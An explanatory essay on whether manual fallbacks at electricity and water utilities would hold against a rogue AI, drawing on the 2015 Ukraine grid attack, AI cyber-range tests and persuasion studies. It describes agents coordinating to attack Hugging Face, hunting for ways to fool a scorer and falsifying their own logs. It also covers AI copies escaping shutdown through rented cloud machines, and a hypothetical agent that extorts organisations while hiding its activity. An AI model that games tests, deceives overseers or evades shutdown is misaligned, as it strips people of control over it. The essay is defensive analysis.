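# Whether manual fallbacks would hold against a patient, persuasive AI adversary

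## What a manual fallback is and what is claimed for it

A manual fallback is a prepared way to keep an essential service running by hand when the company providing it has lost its digital controls or no longer trusts them. Many electricity, water and telecoms companies keep such fallbacks, mainly for storms, equipment faults and hackers. Some people who worry about advanced AI also count them as a safeguard against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and resists correction. They reason that an AI that has taken over a company's software still cannot turn a steel handle in a locked substation. This argument has some merit, but how much depends on who is there to turn the handle and how long they can keep doing it.

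### Running a network with and without its computers

In an electricity control room, a few operators rely on process data, the readings of flow, voltage, pressure and switch position shown on their screens. The readings come from substations, where transformers change the voltage and circuit breakers connect or cut off lines. A small computer at each substation gathers the readings and sends them to a central system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Commands travel in the opposite direction. When an operator selects a breaker on the screen, the substation computer operates it, and its new position appears in the control room seconds later. A water company uses a similar system for pumps, valves, tank levels and chemical dosing. The computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from the office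 systems that handle email and billing. Field crews maintain and repair the equipment, and most substations are empty most of the time.

When crews take over by hand, they have to replace both the remote readings and the remote commands. A crew drives to the substation, switches the controls from remote to local, reads the meters on the panel and turns a handle to open or close the breaker. It reports by radio or telephone to the control room, where someone marks the new position on a diagram and decides on the next step. The order of steps matters because closing a breaker onto a line where colleagues are working can kill them, and reconnecting too many customers at once can trip the supply again. The work is slow, but the loss of oversight is probably worse. An operator who could see every site at a glance now knows only what people at the sites report, and hears nothing about sites where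 nobody is present.

A breaker that a crew closes by hand may still depend on software for its protection, because in many modern substations the relay that senses a short circuit and trips the breaker is a computer. An analog safeguard avoids this dependence. It is a protective device or control that works without software, such as a mechanical switch or gauge. SBA Research's *The Limits to Digitalization* (2022), a set of slides from a Viennese research centre, describes one for spinning machinery. A weight sits on the end of a spring and moves outward as the machine speeds up. At the maximum safe speed, it trips a valve that vents the steam or whatever else drives the machine. No message over a network can change that limit. The device only protects the machine, though, so somebody still has to run the service.

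Isolation means cutting operational technology off from all other networks while the service continues. Operators still rely on the computers inside the boundary, so isolation helps only to the extent that those computers are uncompromised, whereas running by hand does not require them to be.

### Danzig's argument

Richard Danzig, US Navy secretary from 1998 to 2001, did much to bring this older engineering habit into security policy. In a 2014 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he proposed that the United States give up some of the benefits of digital systems wherever national security depends on them. The executive summary, reprinted in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, proposes doing this by stripping systems down so that they do less and have fewer weaknesses, and by building people and other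 non-digital elements into them. He started from the presumption that every digital system is contested territory, as he put it in a set of slides (Danzig, 2015).

Danzig explained in an interview with Walsh (2015), published as *Danzig*, that an analog component is valuable because it lets the operator see what is happening even after an intruder gets in. He never said it would keep intruders out, and it does not. An intruder who controls a power station's software can also falsify the readings on its screens, so that the plant damages itself while everything looks normal. If part of the safety system is analog, the intruder no longer controls both the plant and what the operator sees. Danzig summarized the rule for Bloomberg Businessweek in *In the Age of Cybercrime, the Best Insurance May Be Analog* (2016): "if your main system is digital, you're stronger if your safeguard is analog."

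Joe Weiss, a consultant to the power industry, gave another reason in the same article. Engineers protect plants in layers, but several digital layers can amount to one, because an attacker who gets through the first may find the others no different. Safety engineers call a single event that disables both a system and its backup a common-cause failure. A hand-operated switch does not share the software's weaknesses, but it can fail for other reasons, and it may share other things with the main system, such as the building or the staff.

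The objections at the time were mostly about money. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, called analog backups across the whole US grid "prohibitively expensive", and Michael Assante of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, thought that digitising and connecting brings more benefit than not in 95 percent of applications. Neither objection applies to analog safeguards on only the few most critical pieces of equipment. Danzig himself made a more serious concession when he told Walsh that a committed attacker with a lot of resources can get around all of these measures. He said they are more useful for stopping weaker attackers and for making a strong attacker's work harder and perhaps more visible. Anyone who uses his argument to support safeguards against a rogue AI has to address this concession, because they are concerned with a committed and well-resourced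 attacker.

### Ukraine, December 2015

A real test came the year after Danzig's report. On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers who had gained remote control of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine began opening breakers and cutting customers off. Kyivoblenergo, the first company to report an outage, lost 30 substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. Early accounts said about 80,000 customers lost power, but that figure covered only Kyivoblenergo. About 225,000 lost power across all three companies.

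The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They left computers unusable and knocked out devices that the control rooms needed to reach their substations, and at one company a flood of calls kept customers from reporting outages. Crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. In its first account, in January 2016, SANS reported that restoring all service took three to six hours. Behr and Sobczak (2016) reported in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* that the crews could operate the substations by hand because they still had Soviet-era manual controls.

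In January, after power had been restored, the distributors were still running without SCADA, which remained infected. On 25 February, 64 days after the attack, ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial control security team, reported in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) that all three companies were still working under "constrained operations". The report did not specify the constraints, so nine weeks is a minimum for abnormal running but not necessarily for running everything by hand. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), teaching notes on the case, say the computer systems took months to recover fully. The fallback had to last for the rebuild time, which is how long it takes to restore digital controls that people can trust again. In Ukraine that was at least a couple of hundred times longer than the blackout.

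The case is good but narrow evidence. The US team relied on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations and could not examine the technical evidence, though it found the accounts consistent. SANS and E-ISAC rated the event as low relative to the national power system because it affected a small share of Ukraine's consumers for a short time. The attackers worked remotely and wrecked computers and communications devices, but the transformers and lines were undamaged and crews could drive to them.

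The recovery time of three to six hours also can't be assumed for other countries. SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks manually. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) noted that Ukraine still relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did.

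In 2021, by contrast, attackers got into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States, and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Fuel ran short along the East Coast for a week. SBA Research cautiously repeats the common explanation that the company could not deliver fuel without its billing system. If that is right, a manual fallback for the pumps alone would not have prevented the shutdown.

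### From a US law to an industry programme

American legislators drew directly on Ukraine's experience. Senator Angus King, who introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act with several colleagues in June 2016, told FCW (2016) that an approach based only on increasingly complex software was "doomed to failure". The bill became law in December 2019 as one section of the annual defence authorisation act. It set up a two-year pilot at the national laboratories to study ways of isolating and defending industrial control systems. Utility Dive reported that the bill text included "analog and nondigital control systems" among the options. Congress authorised $11.5 million, but it left participation voluntary and gave no agency new power to regulate, so the Act does not require utilities to keep manual switches.

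The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists results that are mostly guidance: a national strategy for building security into engineering from the start, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, reference designs for electricity companies' operational technology, and a catalogue of 20 kinds of weakness. These may help designers, but they do not show how many substations a crew could still run by hand.

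The electricity industry has worked on ways to run the grid without its digital overlay, called Supplemental Operating Strategies and nicknamed the "MacGyver Project". Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* summarises a 2026 podcast in which Scott Aaronson described them. Aaronson is senior vice president at the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of US investor-owned electric companies. The strategies rely on equipment such as pistol-grip handles, the mechanical switches that a person at a substation uses to open or close a circuit, and Aaronson wants the industry to make sure it keeps them. Like Danzig, he worries that an intelligent adversary, unlike a storm, may tamper with data until operators doubt their own sensors. The podcast does not establish how many utilities have the handles, the staff and the practice to use them at scale.

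### CI Fortify and its three months

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, asked operators of critical infrastructure for two capabilities in *CI Fortify* (2025), its guidance of 13 October. Operators should be able to isolate their vital operational technology, and the systems that support it, for three months while maintaining critical services. They should also be able to rebuild those systems completely and quickly. Critical services are those that keep Australians alive or support national security and economic stability, and the Directorate accepts that other services may suffer in the short term. It does not explain how it arrived at three months.

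The Directorate expects that automated processes which cross the boundary will mostly become manual, but the computers inside will keep working, so this is not a plan to run the country by hand. Anything an attacker left in those computers before isolation would also still be there. The Directorate gives this as a reason for the second capability, under which operators should keep tested, known-good copies of their software and settings offline and spare equipment within quick reach. During a rebuild, the minimum state that keeps a service going "could involve manual processes". Operators therefore need the manual fallback in case isolation comes too late.

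Joint international advice followed in July 2026, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* advice for isolating vital systems, which also points readers to sister programmes in the United States, Britain and Canada. It sets out six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service.
2. Identify the customers who cannot do without it, such as military sites and other lifeline services, and set a target for them, for instance in megawatts or gallons of water a day.
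3. Group systems by how critical they are and how far operators can trust them.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including those to suppliers and neighbouring utilities.
5. Build physical separation and points at which staff can cut the connections.
6. Write an isolation plan, test it regularly and keep a paper copy.

The plan can work in stages. In the agencies' example, an invented transmission company first ends remote workers' access, then cuts the links to office systems, and finally isolates itself completely. The agencies acknowledge several difficulties. A company with widely scattered sites may have to send its data over a telecoms carrier's network, which the agencies want it to treat as hostile. Isolated computers miss security updates, outside specialists can see less, and staff who transfer files on portable drives may also bring in malware. In a crisis, many operators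 will also want the same fuel, chemicals, suppliers and incident responders at once.

The adversaries named in both documents are state-sponsored groups, which may gain access early and hold it for a crisis or conflict, and criminals who want money. The 2025 guidance does not mention AI, though much of its advice would presumably help against any attacker. A criminal group has reason to stop once it is paid, and a government has its own population and economy to lose. Three months may therefore be a sensible planning figure against these adversaries but not against a rogue AI.

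### Two claims that need separate evidence

People who call manual fallbacks a safeguard against AI may be making either of two claims. The survival claim is that essential services would survive an AI's attack. The control claim is that an AI therefore could not take lasting control.

An engineer can check the survival claim if it states a minimum level of service and a holding time, which is how long the manual fallback can deliver that minimum. For the claim to be true, the holding time must be at least as long as the shutdown time, which is how long people need to find and stop every copy of the AI that can still attack. Ukraine's experience supports a modest version of the claim, and CI Fortify aims for a much stronger one.

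Danzig, Aaronson and the Australian agency write about keeping services going under attack by other people, and none of them makes the control claim. That claim also depends on a premise about how an AI would take power, for example that it would have to threaten or cause blackouts, or that it could not last without human labour. The premise may be true, but a working substation does not prove it. Officials could come to follow an AI's instructions for other reasons while the power stayed on, and a government could survive a two-week blackout. A good fallback does weaken the threat to keep the power off unless people obey, because an attacker has less to bargain with if crews can close the breakers again by evening.

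### The example utility

The example utility is an invented regional electricity company. Its figures are also invented, and are used only to illustrate the arguments with numbers.

| The example utility (invented) | Figure |
|---|---|
| Customers | 400,000 |
| Substations, normally unstaffed | 60 |
| People qualified to switch equipment | 120 |
| Diesel for backup generators, without new deliveries | 96 hours |
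| Spare large transformers | 3 |

The company looks well prepared for a repeat of the December 2015 attack, provided that its substations still have working manual controls. If its 120 switching staff work in pairs, there is one pair for each of its 60 substations, which is twice as many sites as Kyivoblenergo lost. Its diesel would last 16 times as long as the slowest restoration in Ukraine. The company looks much less prepared for CI Fortify's three months. Its staff can cover every site at once only if they are all on duty, which leaves nobody to take over while they sleep, and without deliveries the diesel would run out after four days.

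## Specifying the AI adversary

Nobody can say whether a manual fallback would hold without first specifying what the attacker can do. The example utility could probably cope with a repeat of the December 2015 attack. With the same handles, crews and diesel, it might not cope with an attacker that can ring all 120 switching staff at once, giving each a different false instruction in a colleague's voice, or one that can pay people to wreck transformers until the company has used up its three spares.

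Security engineers use the term "threat model" for a statement of what an adversary can and cannot do. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater's summary of their work for the US research organisation RAND, treats a threat model as a basic component of any secure design. For a manual fallback, it has to cover what the AI can do online, whom it can reach, how much money it has and what it cannot do physically.

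### Three levels of adversary

Level one is a group of agents like those of late 2026. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Level two is a large, well-funded organisation of AI copies, each about as good at its job as a human expert. Level three is an AI far above human ability in every field, often called a superintelligence.

| | Level one: late-2026 agents | Level two: organisation of expert-level copies | Level three: far above human ability |
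|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Breaks into company networks that nobody is actively defending; works in groups of hundreds for days | Does whatever a large team of human experts could do, against active defenders, for months | Finds weaknesses that no human expert would find |
| People it can reach | Anyone who will exchange messages with a stranger | Staff, suppliers, officials and hired helpers, by text, voice and video | The same people, with a much better idea of how each will react |
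| Money | Up to $1 million, from a human backer or theft | Up to $1 billion, held through companies and intermediaries | No useful ceiling |
| Physical limits | Has no hands; depends on connected machines and the odd hired or deceived person | Can hire many people, but they need time to travel and may refuse, fail or report it | Still needs a person or machine on site to move a disconnected switch |

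The sums of money are round figures assumed for planning. None of the three AIs starts out self-sufficient. A self-sufficient AI has enough physical machinery to maintain and expand itself without human labour. An AI at any level might hide its intentions and wait before attacking.

### What late-2026 agents can do to a network

Much of the evidence for level one comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers give an AI a target and let it attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs several. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that would take people an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed on "Cooling Tower", a range centred on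 operational technology, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model soon finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Both ranges are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with access to the network.

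The newest result, from 1 December 2026, addresses part of that weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research, and the models had to gain administrator control of its research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

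*AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may be a single fast run. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts, so money limits a level-one attacker mainly when it has to pay for people or equipment.

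The test conditions still favoured the attacker. Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, responded to alarms. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own defences, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. However, The Jakarta Post quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

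A utility should therefore assume that a level-one AI can get through its office network if nobody is watching. But Zero Energy had no substations, and even the slower model's median run lasted under two days, so the result is not evidence that an AI could go on to operate breakers, or keep its access for weeks while people tried to remove it.

A real AI-assisted attack on a utility was less successful. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes how an unknown attacker got into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data collected. Asked to survey the office network, Claude found a server that linked it to industrial systems, recognised the server's importance without having been briefed on industrial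 controls, and tried a long list of passwords on it. They all failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the operational technology.

The models added no new industrial techniques to the Monterrey attack, but they saved the attacker a lot of time. The attacker had no apparent knowledge of water controls, yet had a promising route to them within hours. The attack failed, but that is of limited comfort, because it came before Mythos Preview and the two Astra models, and one weak password might have let it succeed. A person chose the victim and directed the work, so this was not a case of a rogue AI.

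Later attacks with some AI help did disrupt services. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 US officials warned of an AI-generated script aimed at a device that had played a key role in a series of attacks on American water systems. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil water as a precaution. Experts told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and expertise attackers need but had not fundamentally changed how they get in.

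Any description of level one will go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long experts need for them, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months, and the next two leading models exceeded both trends. Similar abilities also reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. In tests from 2025 these models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months, and AISI later measured smaller gaps. AISI's later comparison covers progress only up to February 2026, so the lag behind the Astra models could be longer.

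### Hundreds of agents working together

An attacker that can run one agent can usually run many. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their individual work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

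OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant each to work alone. It mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found they could leave messages for one another through a shared software store. More than 50 agents joined the resulting message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 within five days. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

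The agents soon organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. It also appointed recruiters, which pressed other agents to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results. On 11 July an agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds dropped other projects to exploit it. About 700 took part in the attack, which seems to have been mainly a way to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, so an AI system's own logs may mislead defenders who rely on them. METR found such falsification in about 7 percent of the records it examined, always in small trials.

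The organisation was impressive but wasteful. Agents duplicated work and got into conflicts, and during the period METR studied they never found a general way to fool the scorer. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of every attack coordinator the investigators had identified. The investigators could not establish why.

This is weak evidence either way about a long campaign. The five days partly reflect the investigation's scope, which ended on 13 July. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR also had to rely for much of the reading on AI tools that it calls often unreliable.

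The recruiters also had to win over only other agents, not people. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. These agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and a control-room shift would presumably be harder to recruit. However, the agents did not need a human organiser, and AISI separately reported unprompted autonomy and deception in a test with live internet access.

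### Persuading people

When digital controls fail, crews act on what other people tell them, so an AI that cannot operate a breaker may try to influence the person who can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they had a human or an AI. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the results below are shifts relative to that group.

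| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

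In the fourth experiment, canvassers and an AI each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI's lead seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

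The effects also faded. When the researchers went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared too.

These results are weak evidence that a stranger could persuade a trained operator to open a breaker. The participants were online volunteers who risked at most £1. They had no switching procedure to follow, no colleague to consult and no licence or job to lose. But an attacker that can pass as the shift supervisor may get an operator to comply without changing the operator's opinion, and the experiments did not test impersonation.

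The finding about volume suggests an inexpensive precaution, which is to give short orders in fixed wording over radio or telephone, leaving little room for many arguments. This is an inference from typed conversations, since the researchers did not test speech. Because the effect fades, a patient adversary would probably achieve little with one conversation months before a crisis, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effect.

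### An organisation of expert-level copies

Nobody has yet observed a level-two adversary. The description combines abilities that level-one agents have shown separately, and assumes that they have become reliable and that the adversary has more money and time. In the Hugging Face attack, the coordinators disappeared when their runs ended. A level-two organisation would keep its coordinators, retain what it had learned and continue operating after losing some of its computers. Danzig conceded that a committed, well-resourced attacker of this kind could get around his safeguards.

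If the AI adversary ran 10,000 copies of itself around the clock, they would work as many hours as 42,000 people on 40-hour weeks. It could assign five copies to each of the example utility's 120 switching staff, to study them and contact them under different names, using only 6 percent of the copies. No regional electricity company could match that effort with human staff.

The AI would still have trouble acting in the physical world. It could recruit low-level agents, people hired, often online and for small sums, to carry out tasks for a distant sponsor. To send two people to each of the company's 60 substations on the same night, it would need 120 recruits. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of going to the police beforehand, the chance that none did would be 0.99^120, or about 30 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and recruits who do not know what they are part of have less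 to report. But each extra recruit gives the defenders another chance to discover the plan, which an extra copy of the AI would not necessarily do.

A persuasive AI may also be unable to reach its targets if messaging systems check who is using them, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. Passing those checks would take effort even for a well-funded organisation, and a company can add its own checks to the channels its crews use.

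### Limits on an AI far above human ability

A list of known attacks is of little use at level three, because the AI could presumably think of others. Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for limits that apply to any attacker. They hypothesise that computation, information theory and physics impose such limits, and that engineers can build safeguards on them. They expect these safeguards to slow the attacker, use up its resources and make people more likely to notice the attack, but they do not promise a perfect defence.

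In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan's abilities grow from discovering stored keys to inventing new physics, the defenders take the keys offline, shield their equipment against stray signals and adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message. Alice and Bob share the key beforehand and use it only once.

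The one-time pad is an example of a hard limit on an adversary. Alice encrypts a message *m* with a key *k*, both strings of bits, by sending *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ means flipping each bit of *m* wherever *k* has a 1. Any other message *m′* of the same length would have produced the same *c* with the key *k′* = *c* ⊕ *m′*, and every key was equally likely. AIvan therefore learns only the message's length from *c*, and greater intelligence does not help because *c* contains no other information about the message.

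AIvan could still target Alice or Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that defenders can make it harder, for instance by requiring several people to authorise an action. The limited evidence available supports the claim that persuasion is uncertain, though none of it involves a superintelligence. The AI in the persuasion experiments failed to win over about half of the people who were initially opposed. More than a decade ago, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a series of role-plays and persuaded some, but not all, of his human gatekeepers to release him.

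Critics object that the proposed safeguards have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, a piece of malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control network had no internet connection. Strong encryption does not help if an employee hands over the key, nor does shielding if someone carries the data out of the room. Critics also doubt that defenders would have time to test and retest their safeguards if AI improved very quickly.

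This is a strong objection to isolation as companies practise it, but it applies less to equipment that contains no software. People and devices carried Stuxnet across the air gap to computers on the other side. Malware cannot infect a breaker that moves only when somebody turns a handle. The one-time pad also remains mathematically secure, but it provides secrecy, which a utility mostly does not need. A field crew needs to know that an order is genuine, and secrecy alone cannot establish that. Some authentication codes offer comparable guarantees, but they do not help if the attacker has already deceived the person who issues the order.

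A more fundamental objection is that only another superintelligence could stop a superintelligence. The AI might use plans that no human could have devised, and so nobody would have blocked, or plans that people would not recognise until too late. Humans would then need AI helpers of similar ability to find and block those plans. But such helpers might also be able to take over if they joined forces with the superintelligence. This argument is plausible but unproven, since it assumes that no simpler barrier would be enough.

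A simpler barrier may be enough to stop some attacks. A hand-operated breaker blocks every plan that depends on operating it through software, including plans nobody has thought of, and it works without help from an AI. The RAND hypothesis is weaker where it relies on people detecting an attack, because a crew carrying out a harmful order that looks routine would notice nothing wrong. The AI could also ignore the breaker and target the fuel, the staff or the officials who decide which customers get power.

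A company can test its holding time against level-one agents and roughly estimate it for level two, but it has no sound basis for stating one for level three. Against level-three agents, it can only make narrower claims, such as that nobody can close a particular breaker without standing in front of it, which an engineer can check by inspecting the breaker.

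## Deciding how long the fallback must last

A company that knows its holding time still has to decide how long is long enough, and people who have thought about rogue AI disagree about the answer. Some see manual operation as a temporary measure, with crews keeping the power and water on for days or weeks while other people find the AI and switch it off. Others think nobody may manage to switch it off, in which case the crews would have to carry on indefinitely.

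### Bridge or permanent arrangement

The argument for a bridge starts from an AI's need for computing power. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says AI agents would need enormous computing power to take over the internet on a major scale. The advanced chips this requires are scarce, and he thinks an AI would need human help to get many more of them. If he is right, the most capable copies are probably in large data centres, which people could begin to trace through their owners, staff and electricity bills.

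Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* reports the opposing view of Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies. He says an AI could start running on the machines of a company that rents out computing power, either by paying for them itself or by secretly using a customer's account. It could then spread by breaking into more machines or renting them, and the company that built it could no longer switch it off.

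These views conflict less than they seem to. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News that the internet's diversity is a defence, because millions of routers from different manufacturers leave an attacker with "no central switch to flip". However, people trying to stop an AI would also lack such a switch, and an AI would not need to compromise the whole internet to keep a regional electricity company from trusting its computers.

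The shortage of chips is a better reason for optimism, though it limits training a new AI more than running a finished one. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. The sites that could run a model are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to spot than those that could train one.

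Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a major cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. Sean Lawson, who writes about cybersecurity policy, replied in *The Day After 2* (2026) that cyber policy has followed the same script for thirty years, and that news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. His criticism is a fair warning against taking anyone's dates on trust. Planners still have to choose a duration, but they have good reason to write down the assumptions behind it.

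### The holding-time test

The survival claim requires the holding time to cover the shutdown time. That is enough only if trusted digital controls are ready at the moment the last copy stops. They were not ready in Ukraine, where crews restored power within hours but the companies were still working under constraints nine weeks later. The full test is therefore:

holding time > shutdown time + rebuild time

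The holding time depends on the minimum service the company promises. A company that promises power only to hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges can usually last longer than one that promises it to everybody. Whatever the minimum, the holding time ends when the company runs out of something it cannot do without, such as staff, fuel or spare parts.

The shutdown time starts when the crews take over, even if nobody yet knows an AI is responsible. It includes working out what is happening, finding the AI's copies, stopping them and checking that none is left. The checking may take longest, because confirming that one computer has stopped is much easier than showing that no others are running.

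The rebuild time covers wiping or replacing the affected computers, reinstalling software from trusted copies, and testing the result before it controls anything. Some of this work can begin during the search. If a company can do 10 days of a 21-day rebuild before the search ends, on equipment that has never been connected to a network, it can take 10 days off the total. Adding the search and rebuild times in full is the cautious assumption, and the right one for a company that doesn't yet know how the AI got in, because a rebuild started early might repeat the same weakness.

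Three cases with invented figures illustrate how much the answer depends on where the AI is running.

| Where the AI is running | Shutdown time | Rebuild time | The fallback must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's data centres | 2 days | 21 days | 23 days |
| Several cloud providers | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Unknown machines worldwide | Unknown | Unknown | No known end date |

The rebuild takes longer in the cloud case because the AI has had more time to get into other companies' systems, and those companies all want the same engineers and equipment at once.

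CI Fortify's three-month target would cover the one-company case almost four times over. It would cover the cloud case with at most a day or two to spare, and could fall a day short, because three calendar months can be as few as 89 days. The target is also for isolated systems whose computers still work, and a company that has to do without those computers will probably not last as long. The example utility's 96 hours of diesel would get it through the two-day shutdown in the one-company case, but it would need fuel deliveries for the last 19 days.

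If the AI is running on unknown machines, no stockpile is large enough. The company would have to keep training new staff and obtaining fuel and parts for as long as the AI remained at large, and its suppliers would have the same problem.

Even if nobody can eradicate the AI, a company might not have to run everything by hand forever. If it could rebuild its controls inside a boundary that the AI cannot cross, it would not have to wait for the last copy to stop, and its holding time would only have to exceed its rebuild time. It would then run isolated computers indefinitely, which is much easier than manual operation. But the boundary would have to stay intact for years against an adversary that can still reach the company's staff and suppliers, so the company cannot rely on this approach.

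### Why two days may be optimistic

The one-company case assumes that somebody with authority over the data centres wants to stop the AI and can. Colgan and colleagues examined what would happen in the United States if that were not so. They describe six increasingly drastic steps, each of which might fail:

1. The developer, or the company using the AI, notices what it is doing. The AI may hide its activity, or nobody may be watching closely enough.
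2. They disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords and accounts. It may have accounts that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts the model down. Copies may already be running on machines the developer does not control.
4. The data centre's operator shuts the building down. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time.
5. Authorities compel network companies to cut the AI off. They have to reach many private firms, and the AI may get out through any connection they miss.
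6. The electricity company cuts the power. Backup generators may keep the building running, or the AI may use computers abroad.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity quickly. Even if they did, it might not help, because in two recent events data centres kept running on their own backup power after losing their grid connection. An electricity company therefore can't assume that a blackout affecting its customers would also stop the AI.

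The paper's invented example is an only moderately capable AI on identifiable hardware. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs its copy in rented data-centre space, outside the developer's control. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments from them. It gives the firm falsified logs throughout, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

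Those hidden weeks would lengthen the rebuild, since any backup made during them might contain the intruder. They would not use up any holding time if the utilities were still running normally.

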